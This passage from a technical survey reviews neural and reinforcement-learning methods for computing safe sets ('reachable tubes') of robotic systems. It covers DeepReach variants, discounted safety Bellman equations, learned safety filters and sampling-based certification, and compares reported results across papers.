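| Rimless wheel | 2 | 44% | 51% | Grid |
| Bicycle robot among obstacles | 5 | 41% | 61% | Coarse grid |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 33% | None |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62% | 69% | None |

The rimless wheel, a hub with spokes but no rim, is a simple model of walking. It has no control input, and its speed drops suddenly whenever a new spoke hits the ground. On this system ExactBC found 98 percent of the true volume and DeepReach 89 percent, with most of DeepReach's errors near the states where this drop occurs.

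For the bicycle robot, the two tubes looked about equally good before the correction, with 95 and 92 percent of the true volume. After it, ExactBC kept 61 percent of the state space and DeepReach only 41. Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between the obstacles were responsible. Large errors in a few places barely change the volume of a tube, but they raise the threshold everywhere.

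A variant without the factor $T-t$, $V_\theta = l + O_\theta$, did worse than DeepReach on three of the four systems, so the gain comes from fixing the value at time $T$, not just from learning the difference between $V$ and $l$.

### Labels from simulated trajectories

The version of DeepReach that failed on the drone problem already had ExactBC's exact end condition. Feng, Qiu and Bansal attribute such failures to the weak training signal from the residual, and their method, DeepReach-MPC, adds approximate values as labels. MPC stands for model predictive control, which chooses a control by simulating its consequences.

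To make a label, the program picks a random state and time and simulates 100 random control sequences. It keeps the sequence with the highest safety margin, tries 100 variations of it, and repeats this for ten rounds. The label is the lowest $l$ along the best trajectory. Later points on the same trajectory give more labels with almost no extra computation. For the drone, 300 starting points produced about 10,000 labels in a second.

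Because a search cannot find a control better than the best one, its labels can only be too low, apart from time-step errors, and low labels are cautious. But good control sequences are hard to find over long horizons, so the method simulates only 0.2 seconds at a time and uses the network's own value at the end of each simulation. Errors in that value can make labels for longer horizons too high or too low.

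Training has three phases. The network first fits the labels alone. It then trains on labels and residual together, working backward in time. The final phase gives 100 times the usual weight to labels that expose a false-safe state. The table compares the full method with versions that use only one source of information. It lists the volume recovered with failures limited to one in 1,000, as a share of the true tube in the last row and of the state space in the others.

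| System | Variables | Equation only | Labels only | Both | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus motor strength | 0% | 0% | 25% | Grid |
| Race car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76% | None |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71% | 43% | 94% | None |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 38% | Not reported | 97% | From smaller problems |

For the drone, the true safe share is 26 percent, so the combined method recovered nearly all of it. Its mean squared error was 0.009. A network trained on labels alone had an error of 0.41, even with about ten million labels, a thousand times as many as the combined method used. Labels give approximate values of $V$ at scattered states, and the equation relates the values at neighbouring states.

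On the race car, the output of the network trained only on the equation stayed at $l$, so the network labelled a car unsafe only if the car was already off the track. The combined method needed many more labels than on the quadrotor, where 5,000 starts gave 90 percent. On the race car, it recovered nothing with 150,000 starts and 76 percent with 300,000.

### Labels with an opponent

DeepReach-MPC assumes there is no disturbance. Adding one turns the problem into a game, where searching over both players' inputs together is much harder because a control sequence that works against one disturbance may fail against another. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) splits the search in two. It generates one set of labels by searching over the control while the disturbance follows the gradient of the current network, and the other set by reversing the roles.

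One set of labels can be too high if the network's disturbance is too weak, because the best control found against it then does too well. The other set can be too low if the network's control is weak. Neither set therefore has the one-sided property of the single-player labels, and the method relies on both players improving during training.

The main test with a known answer is a chase between two small wheeled robots, with six variables and a three-second horizon. These figures are the unsafe shares of the region that Teoh and colleagues examined and the overlap they report between each learned set and the grid solution, where 1 is a perfect match.

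| Method | Unsafe share | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 1.000 |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 |

DeepReach's tube had a volume of 4.60 percent, compared with 7.51 percent for the true tube, so it missed at least 39 percent of the true tube. The overlap between the two could be at most 0.61, yet DeepReach's reported overlap is almost as high as MADR's. The reported figures match the overlap of the safe sets, which are so large that even serious errors hardly affect it. MADR's tube was slightly too large, and its reported overlap implies that it labeled almost no unsafe states as safe.

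Teoh and colleagues also ran chases from 100 starts that the grid solution classifies as barely safe. Against a pursuer controlled by the grid solution, an evader using MADR was caught in 17 chases and one using DeepReach in 71. An evader using the grid solution was caught in 10, so the grid solution, though treated as ground truth, also has errors near the boundary.

Givens and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking when they retrained both methods. On Air3D, MADR labelled 2.7 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.2 percent for DeepReach. In the six-variable version, the figures were 2.0 and 1.2 percent. Their training runs were about a tenth as long as Teoh and colleagues', used far fewer labels, and covered a horizon of one second instead of three. Their version of DeepReach also had the exact end condition. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so an advantage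 measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

MADR's larger test problems have no known solution. In simulated flights of a 13-variable quadrotor in wind, MADR kept the vehicle safe 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent for a reinforcement learning method. In a 20-variable chase between two drones, the MADR evader was caught in at most 7 percent of runs against every pursuer tested. These simulations can compare controllers, but a high survival rate against imperfect pursuers does not show where the boundary of the tube lies.

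Teoh and colleagues also ran the chase on real robots for up to 500 seconds. Against a pursuer using the grid solution, the DeepReach evader lasted 11 seconds on average, the MADR evader 15 and the grid evader 31. Each average covers only six starts.

### Doing without the gradient

All these methods differentiate the network to find the best control, but the gradient is least reliable where $V$ has kinks. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gradient by using the short-step rule from which the equation is derived. This rule needs only the values at the possible next states.

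For many vehicles, the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, so the best choice for each input is one of its limits, such as full braking. For each input, the method compares the values of the next states produced by the upper and lower limits and keeps the better limit. This takes only two network evaluations per input.

A second network learns to imitate these choices, which allows many steps to be simulated quickly. The value network then trains on a mix of one-step results and longer simulations.

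The method also divides the time horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. Once a network is trained, its weights stay fixed, and its values provide the terminal condition for the window before it. Later training therefore cannot make accurate values worse, as it can when one network covers the whole horizon.

With finite time steps, the best input can lie between its limits, so the method would not be exact even with perfect training. Feng, Sahin and colleagues prove that the resulting error disappears as the step shrinks and that, without a disturbance, it is always on the cautious side. In practice, shorter steps did not always help. In one test, the success rate was 82 percent with 0.025-second steps and 99.7 percent with 0.05-second steps, because shorter steps require a longer chain, over which more errors can accumulate.

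That test was the narrow passage from the original DeepReach experiments, with the horizon extended to eight seconds. The cars started at low speed from opposite ends, facing their goals, so a safe solution was sure to exist. The new method succeeded from 99.7 percent of these starts, and DeepReach-MPC from 2.5 percent. For the rest of the ten-variable state space, there is no known answer to check the methods against.

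In another test, a 13-variable quadrotor has to fly through a gate within strict speed limits. The new method succeeded from 4.8 percent of random starts, DeepReach-MPC from 0.6 percent and a carefully tuned planner from 2.1 percent. DeepReach-MPC's network, which uses sine activations, produced strong ripples near the sharp edges of the failure set. Most starts cannot succeed because gravity soon makes the quadrotor exceed its speed limit. Nobody knows the true share of safe starts, so it is unclear how much better a method could do.

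The publisher-subscriber system does have a known answer, and on it the new method is only slightly more accurate than DeepReach-MPC. With 40 variables, the mean squared error was 0.006 for the new method and 0.007 for DeepReach-MPC. With 80 variables, it was 0.023 and 0.026. The new method helps mainly with long horizons and abrupt failure boundaries, rather than with large numbers of variables.

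Feng, Sahin and colleagues also used the method to train a safety filter for racing. The network's input was a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the nearby track and measurements such as the car's speed. On a radio-controlled car with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision. Without the filter, the same controller collided three times in the first lap. The car relied on an external motion-capture system for its position, and a nearby laptop did the computing. The test shows that the filter can work on real hardware, but a filter that failed once in every 20 laps would still be quite likely to complete ten laps without a collision.

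### Choosing where to train

Random training points become less useful as the number of variables grows. If the important region covers half of each axis, a random point lands in it one time in four with two variables, but only about once in a trillion with 40. Park and Tu's method, Steer2Reach, therefore trains on states that the system is likely to visit. It simulates trajectories in which both sides follow the current network, adds random noise to spread the trajectories out, and computes the residual along them. The trajectories change as the network improves. The method needs no labels and no gradual extension of the time range.

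Park and Tu compared it with training on uniformly random points and with DeepReach-MPC. The table gives the relative error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square of the true $V$.

| System | Variables | Random points | DeepReach-MPC | Steer2Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Air3D | 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 1.77 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

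These three systems have known answers. For the race car and the quadrotor, Park and Tu instead measured how well each network's safe set agreed with simulations under its own control. This only checks whether a network's value function matches its controller, so a poor controller with an equally pessimistic value function would score well. On the quadrotor, the overlap was 0.95 for Steer2Reach and 0.99 for DeepReach-MPC. Park and Tu also report a score they call precision, but their formula gives the share of actually safe states that the network labels safe, so it isn't affected by unsafe states that the network labels safe.

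Steer2Reach did much worse on the race car, with an overlap of 0.74 compared with 0.96. At high speed the car's equations are very sensitive to small errors, so the simulated trajectories often became unstable and left the region of interest. Discarding the bad states or moving them back to the edge did not help, because the remaining points were concentrated in the wrong places. DeepReach-MPC also relies on simulations, but it still computes the residual at random points, so bad trajectories affect it less.

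### Does the cost depend on dimension?

Bansal and Tomlin proposed that the computational resources DeepReach needs depend on the complexity of the tube and not directly on the number of variables. Paudel and Borquez repeated the claim in a slightly weaker form, with complexity as the main factor. If this is right, neural methods avoid the exponential growth that limits grids, at least for systems with simple tubes.

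The original training times, from 16 hours for three variables to 25 hours for ten, are limited evidence for the claim because Bansal and Tomlin chose the number of iterations in advance. Each iteration took about half a second on every system, so the times show that an iteration takes about as long with ten variables as with three, but not how many iterations a given accuracy requires. Nobody can determine that number for the nine- and ten-variable problems without a known answer. The only controlled comparison is between Air3D and its six-variable version, where the error stayed the same, but both describe the same three-variable game.

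Later results give better evidence that complexity matters. DeepReach-MPC took five hours to train on the seven-variable race car, three on the 13-variable quadrotor and 2.8 on the 40-variable system, and the race car also needed the most labels. Plain DeepReach failed on a drone with two state variables but recovered 71 percent of the state space for the quadrotor. The quadrotor problem is also easier than its 13 variables suggest. For example, the obstacle is an infinitely tall cylinder, so the quadrotor's height makes no difference.

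The number of variables also matters. The 40-variable system has one publisher, which follows its own dynamics, and 39 subscribers. Each subscriber responds only to the publisher and to its own control, so the problem consists of 39 copies of a two-variable problem that share one variable. Adding subscribers adds variables without adding a new kind of interaction. In Park and Tu's test of this system, the network trained on random points still predicted a region that had no overlap with the simulated one. When they varied the size of the system from two to 500 variables, the error grew much faster with random points than with Steer2Reach, so the effect of adding variables depends on where the method trains.

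When the number of variables rose from 40 to 80, the mean squared errors of DeepReach-MPC and the gradient-free method nearly quadrupled, although the share of states they wrongly counted as able to reach the target stayed near 2 percent. The errors therefore grew with dimension, but the growth was far from exponential. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. They suggest that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler structure than the number of variables implies.

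Of these tests, only the publisher-subscriber system has both more than six variables and a known answer, which is known only because the system splits into small parts. A system of three vehicles that can all collide with one another does not split this way, and no one has yet measured the error of a learned tube for it.

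## Value functions learned by reinforcement learning and tested as safety filters

DeepReach and most of its successors need a formula for the dynamics, and most also need a network whose gradient is accurate enough to choose controls. Reinforcement learning needs neither. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and improves its estimates from the results. It requires only a record of single steps, each containing the state, the action, the next state and the value of $l$.

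The method starts from the short-step rule for the tube, with an unlimited horizon:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the control applied during one time step, and $s'$ is the resulting state. If there is a disturbance, $s'$ is the worst state it can produce for each $a$.

Without a model, a program cannot predict where an untried action would lead, so it learns $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The value of the state is then $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. For each recorded step, the program computes the right-hand side of the equation from its current estimates and moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the result. When the actions are continuous, such as the torques in a robot's joints, one network (the critic) learns $Q$, and another (the actor) learns to choose the action with the highest $Q$.

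Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so it can discourage crashes by subtracting a penalty for each one. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* on a point that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It worked only with a well-chosen penalty. With two thin obstacles in the way, controllers trained this way hit them from many starting positions that had a safe path. A controller trained on the lowest margin along the path had few such failures.

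### A car in three states

Repeating the plain update does not always give the right answer. Suppose a car can be in one of three states:

- parked 2 m from the wall ($l = 2$), where it stays
- 3 m from the wall and moving too fast to stop ($l = 3$), so that it crashes in the next step
- crashed ($l = -1$), where it also stays.

The true values are 2, −1 and −1. But for the parked car, the equation is $V = \min(2, V)$, which holds for every number up to 2. If the first guess is 0, every update returns 0, and the parked car counts as unsafe forever. The values can also never settle. If a car alternated between two safe states with first guesses of 0 and 1, the two guesses would swap at every update.

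Wrong solutions of the plain equation are always too low. If a solution has the value $c$ at some state, then $l$ is at least $c$ there, and some action leads to a state whose value is also at least $c$. Repeating such actions keeps $l$ at $c$ or above forever, so the true value is at least $c$. Such a solution has no false-safe states, but it may label every state unsafe. A grid solver avoids this problem by starting from $V = l$ and working down. A network in training makes errors in both directions, and the plain update cannot correct a value that has fallen too low in a loop like the one in the parked-car example.

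### The discount and the failures it hides

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

If two guesses differ by at most $e$ at every state, taking a minimum or a maximum cannot increase the difference, and the factor $\gamma$ then shrinks it to at most $\gamma e$. An update with this property is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any first guess. For the parked car with $\gamma = 0.9$, a first guess of 0 becomes 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.54, and approaches 2.

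Fisac and colleagues checked this method's results against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

The discounted equation has a different solution from the original one, though. For the car that is about to crash, it gives $V = 3(1-\gamma) - \gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is −0.6, which still has the right sign, but for $\gamma = 0.7$ it is +0.2, which wrongly classifies the car as safe. We can interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step. A run that ends before the crash counts as a success, so the discounted value is never below the true one. Even an exact solution of the discounted equation can therefore mistake unsafe states for safe ones, but not the reverse.

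The effect grows with the time left before failure. Suppose $l$ is 1 until an unavoidable crash $k$ steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$, which is positive when the crash is far enough away. The table shows when this happens and how many exact updates are needed to shrink an error by a factor of 100.

| $\gamma$ | Doomed states look safe from | At 50 steps per second | Updates needed |
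|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps ahead | 0.14 s | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps ahead | 1.4 s | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps ahead | 14 s | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps ahead | 139 s | 46,050 |

A $\gamma$ close to 1 gives an accurate tube but slow convergence, so most programs start with a lower $\gamma$ and raise it during training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert, compares two discounted equations, one of which contracts faster. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the 2019 discount as ad hoc.

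### A discount that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, place the discount elsewhere. They multiply the value of $l$ at a time $r$ in the future by $e^{-\lambda r}$ and then take the lowest result along the trajectory. This factor is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of $l$, and a trajectory that fails still has a negative value. If one checks $l$ only once per step, the equation becomes

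$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s') \Big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount over one step. They prove that their update is a contraction and that its solution gives exactly the true tube.

The proof assumes that there is no disturbance, that the dynamics and the failure set do not change over time, and that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous in the state. The failure function also has to be Lipschitz continuous and bounded, so it is passed through a function that flattens out at large distances.

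With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three-state example now has the values 0 for the parked car, −0.9 for the car about to crash and −1 for the crashed car. The parked car's value is zero because its 2 m margin is discounted toward zero as the horizon grows. Every state that can stay safe forever also has value zero, so the tube is the set of states with $V < 0$. The condition $V \le 0$, which El-Hajj and colleagues also use in places, would label every state unsafe. With an unlimited horizon, this $V$ no longer measures how close a safe state is to danger.

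Discounting also requires the network to be very accurate. With their discount of $\lambda = 1$ per second, a crash five seconds ahead has a value of less than 1 percent of $l$ at the crash, and the network has to distinguish that from zero. The equation preserves the tube, but a small error in the network can still leave such states out of the learned tube.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a constant-speed car that has to avoid a circular region. In their plots, the edge of the learned tube closely followed the edge computed by a grid solver. The problem has only three variables, and training used exact simulations of a known model. They leave open whether training a network on their equation always converges.

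### Looking further ahead on a humanoid robot

The discounted update passes information about a crash back only one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a random number of steps $n$, usually around 100, and takes the lowest $l$ the robot reached during them. With probability $\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1, it also includes the network's estimate for the final state. This makes the update a contraction for any $\delta < 1$, and the solution approaches the true value as the average $n$ grows. The proof implies that for any finite average $n$, the value errs toward calling states safe, as it does with the ordinary discount.

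They learned the value function of a fixed walking controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, then applied that function to recordings of the real robot. People pushed the robot in one test and threw balls at it in the other. The table gives the share of doomed states that each network labelled safe. The last column is for a network trained on the outcomes of complete simulated runs.

| Test | Discounted update | λ-Reachability | Complete runs |
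|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72% | 31% | 23% |

When a ball was about to hit the robot, the new method gave on average 74 percent of the longest possible warning time, and the discounted update gave 14 percent.

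The comparison probably makes the discounted update look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues trained each network for only 2,000 steps, too few for one-step updates to carry much information back from distant failures. If $n$ is always 1, their equation reduces to the discounted one with $\gamma = \delta$, and that version did almost as badly, with 47 percent on flat ground.

Tests on the real robot also showed a problem that changing the equation cannot fix. Even the network trained on complete runs went from 0.1 percent in simulation to 20 percent when people pushed the robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors caused this, and the robot's true motion may also differ from the simulator's. No filter acted on these values, so the test measured how good the warnings were, not how many falls they would prevent.

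### Reaching a target

When the system has to reach a target without failing on the way, a discount errs in the safe direction. Hsu and colleagues use the reach-avoid convention from the theorem section, where $l \le 0$ describes the target, $g > 0$ the forbidden states, and a low value is good:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\; \min\big\{l(s),\, \min_a V(s')\big\} \Big\}.$$

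A run that ends early now counts as a success only if the system is already at the target. The discounted set therefore always lies inside the true one. Hsu and colleagues prove that it grows as $\gamma$ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

This guarantee applies to the exact solution, but a trained network can wrongly predict either success or failure. Tests compared each network's predictions with what happened when its own controller ran. The rate of false success predictions was 6.6 and 7.9 percent for two versions of a simple car, 20 percent for a six-variable lunar lander, and 23.3 percent for a six-variable attacker-defender game.

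### The rule of the safety filter

A safety filter needs a rule for when to overrule the controller that performs the task. With a learned $Q$, the usual rule is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s, u_{\text{task}}) > \varepsilon,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{task}}$ is the action the task controller proposes, $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is the threshold, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the recovery policy, which chooses the action with the highest $Q$.

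The rule tests the proposed action as well as the present state. For example, a car at 10 m/s that needs 10 m to stop is safe at 10.8 m from the wall. If it coasts for 0.1 seconds, it will be 9.8 m away and unable to stop in time. The filter therefore has to reject coasting, even though $V$ is still 0.8 m.

If $Q$ solves the undiscounted equation exactly, the filter never fails with $\varepsilon = 0$, because a positive $Q(s,a)$ means that the next state also has a positive value, so an acceptable action always remains. This argument does not hold for the discounted equation. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the car that is about to crash would have a value of +0.2. The threshold is meant to cover such errors as well as the network's, but it is large enough only if it exceeds the largest overestimate, which is usually unknown.

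The rule intervenes as little as possible, but it does so abruptly. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that the motion becomes jittery if the task controller keeps pushing toward the boundary. There are several ways to soften this:

- *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which applies filters to a robot hand, describes a rule that makes the smallest correction needed. A parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes as the boundary gets closer.
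- In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai sample many actions and choose the one closest to the proposed action that still passes the test. This worked better overall than taking the first action from the recovery policy. It also relies more on the critic, because the chosen action may only just pass.
- Rao and colleagues train a single policy for both the task and safety, which stops earning reward once its expected reward exceeds its safety value. They report almost no safety violations in simulated tests with an adversarial disturbance. Their convergence proof covers systems with finitely many states, not neural networks.

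A planner can also use $V$ directly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, require every short plan to end in a state with $V \ge \varepsilon$. The planner therefore accounts for the safety boundary early, rather than relying on a filter to intervene near it. They learned $V$ for a robot arm with 14 state variables using a version of DeepReach, and tested the planner on a real arm carrying a load past obstacles. The planner kept to the safety limits better than a filter did, with competitive task performance. Their proof that the planner can always find another safe plan assumes that $V$ is exact.

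### Filters that work from images

A robot that handles objects often has only camera images, not a list of state variables. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed latent safety filters in 2025. Their method first trains a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list changes with each action. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes, a classifier trained on labelled images of failures then replaces $l$, and the program learns $V$ by reinforcement learning within the world model's predictions.

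The filter can use only what the latent state contains. A single photograph of a car 14 m from a wall looks the same at 10 m/s, when the car can stop, as at 15 m/s, when it needs 22.5 m. If the latent state does not include speed, the filter must give both cars the same label, and one label will be wrong. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a proof that a world model can do well at its training task while discarding every unstable part of the motion. The paper compares three remedies: training a safety classifier on top of the finished world model, adding safety labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on safety labels alone. The first cannot recover information that the world model has discarded.

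Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, asked whether one filter can protect different robots. The same gripper movement can be safe for one arm and drive another arm's elbow into an obstacle. Their network therefore receives the position, orientation and velocity of each link, and its recovery policy controls the joints directly. In simulations with five two-armed robots and five tasks, they trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth. The filter lowered the fifth robot's collision rate, and training on four robots worked better than training on one. The large pretrained network that processes the images was not retrained for each test, so the fifth robot was new only to the filter.

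Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter a sentence naming what to avoid, so the same scene can have different values under different instructions. The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, and it generalized partially to instructions not used in training.

They also tested eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as judges of whether a failure has occurred. Each judge answers only yes or no, so $l$ has two values. If these are 1 and −1, the formula $1 - 2\gamma^k$ applies exactly, and the discount hides distant failures, as in the table above. A failure that the judge misses also makes $V$ too high at every state that leads to it.

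### What a collision rate measures

Most tests of filters count collisions with and without the filter, but the result depends heavily on the controller being filtered. For example, the filter from the opening section places the boundary at 8.3 m when the car needs 10 m to stop. Its collision rate is 0 percent with a driver who always brakes fully at 15 m, and so never triggers the filter, but 100 percent with a driver who never brakes.

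A collision rate therefore means little without knowing how often the filter intervened and what happened afterwards. The intervention rate also helps reveal a filter that is too restrictive, since one that never lets the robot move prevents every collision. The earlier test with a radio-controlled car was informative because the controller did collide without the filter.

A filter can work well without having learned the true tube. The recovery policy is one particular controller, so its tube can be larger than the best possible controller's, as Rao and colleagues note. If the policy brakes too gently, a filter with an accurate critic still keeps the car from crashing, but it intervenes in many places where the car is in no danger. A critic can also overestimate how safe its recovery policy is, as the false-success rates reported by Hsu and colleagues show.

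They avoid this last error by simulating the recovery policy before each action. The filter accepts the action only if the simulated run from the next state succeeds, so an exact simulator produces no false successes. The check is weaker when there is an opponent, because the simulation must assume how the opponent will behave. In the attacker-defender game, Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and tried up to 59,049 other sequences of defender moves in each round of the search. For a third of these states, they found a sequence that stopped the attacker.

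## Guarantees from sampled trajectories

Hsu and colleagues simulate the recovery policy before each action. The same kind of simulation can test a whole learned tube before anyone relies on it, using the trained network, a simulator and many random starting states. The test treats the network as a black box, so it works equally well for DeepReach, reinforcement learning and a grid solution.

### What one simulation proves

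Let $\tilde V(x)$ be the learned value of a state. Let $J(x)$ be the lowest value of $l$ along a simulated trajectory that starts at $x$ and follows the network's own policy. Without a disturbance,

$$J(x) \le V(x),$$

because the true value $V$ is the best result that any control can achieve. If the simulated trajectory avoids failure, then $J > 0$, so $V > 0$ and the state is safe, however wrong $\tilde V$ may be. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, built a correction method on this inequality.

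A failed simulation proves less, since a better controller might have succeeded, but treating the state as unsafe is cautious.

When there is a disturbance, a successful simulation shows that a state is safe only if it used the worst disturbance for that policy. For the car whose brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², a simulation at 5 m/s² shows it stopping from 10 m/s with 11 m available, but in the worst case it needs 12.5 m. Computing the disturbance from the network's gradient doesn't solve the problem, because an inaccurate gradient can produce a disturbance weaker than the worst case. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The simulator must also match the real system, and a successful simulation shows safety only over the simulated horizon.

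### Raising the threshold

A state normally counts as safe if $\tilde V > 0$. Lin and Bansal replace zero with a threshold $\delta$. The ideal threshold is the highest learned value at any state from which the network's policy fails:

$$\delta^* = \max\{\tilde V(x) : J(x) \le 0\}.$$

Every state with $\tilde V > \delta^*$ is then safe. Finding this maximum exactly would require checking every state, so they estimate it by sampling:

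1. Start with $\delta = -\infty$, so that every state is a candidate.
2. Draw $N$ random states with $\tilde V > \delta$ and simulate the policy from each.
3. If any simulation fails, raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the failures and repeat step 2 with new states.
4. Stop when all $N$ simulations succeed.

In practice this took three or four rounds. The final threshold can be negative, in which case the correction makes the tube smaller.

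One test system was a car that moves at a constant 0.6 m/s and has to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m. For a well-trained network, the threshold was $-0.0016$ m. When Lin and Bansal stopped training after 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000, the threshold rose to 0.37 m, more than the circle's radius. In their plots, the corrected tube contained the whole grid tube, but the uncorrected one did not. The size of the correction therefore also shows how good a network is when there is no known solution to compare it with. Feng and colleagues used a later version of the correction to obtain the recovered volumes for DeepReach-MPC.

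The poorly trained network's errors were largest near one heading, but the single threshold enlarged the tube at every heading. To limit this enlargement, Lin and Bansal trained another network to predict the outcome of each simulation, sorted the states into ten groups by those predictions, and gave each group its own threshold. This increased the safe volume by 35 percent.

On a nine-variable problem with three cars, the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. Of a million further simulations started in the remaining states, about five failed.

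### How many samples are enough

Suppose someone fixes the threshold first and then draws $N$ random states from the set it labels safe. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of that set leads to failure, each sample misses the bad states with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$. All $N$ samples miss them with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep the risk of such a misleading result at or below $\beta$, one needs

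$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, this gives $N \approx 13{,}800$. If all 13,800 simulations succeed, then with 99.9999 percent confidence, at most one state in 1,000 leads to failure.

Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold requires about ten times as many samples. Increasing confidence requires far fewer extra samples, since lowering $\beta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-16}$ raises $N$ only to about 36,800. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so a 40-variable system needs no more simulations than a car, though each one may take longer.

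Lin and Bansal used a standard formula that requires more samples, $N \ge (2/\varepsilon)(\ln(1/\beta)+1)$, which gives 75,683 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$. The extra samples are useful because a bad set has another chance to pass in each round of their method. Over $M$ rounds with fresh samples, the total risk is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$, or about $10^{-32}$ for ten rounds with 75,683 samples each.

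### Allowing some failures

Requiring every simulation to succeed means that one bad state can raise the threshold for the entire state space. Lin and Bansal addressed this a year later in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. If a share $\varepsilon$ of states leads to failure, the number of failures among $N$ samples follows a binomial distribution. After seeing $k$ failures, one can still conclude that the true share is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

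$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer when the true share is exactly $\varepsilon$. With $k=0$ it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. These are the approximate sample sizes for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$:

| Failures seen | Samples needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
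| 0 | 13,800 | 0 |
| 1 | 16,700 | 0.006% |
| 10 | 34,400 | 0.029% |
| 100 | 156,000 | 0.064% |

With more samples, the observed rate can be closer to the limit of 0.1 percent.

For the three cars, 56 percent of the state space was certified as safe when no sampled trajectory was allowed to fail, with at most 0.001 percent of the certified states leading to failure. Relaxing that limit to 0.026 percent raised the certified share to 81 percent. In one example, 731 of about 3.7 million simulations failed.

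Another remedy is to improve the learned values before choosing the threshold. Lin and Bansal retrained the network to predict the policy's simulated outcome from each sampled state, while leaving the policy unchanged. They gave errors on the cautious side only a thousandth of the usual weight, so that training concentrated on states whose values were too high. They call this the outlier-adjusted approach. The table shows the share of the state space certified with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$.

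| System | Variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

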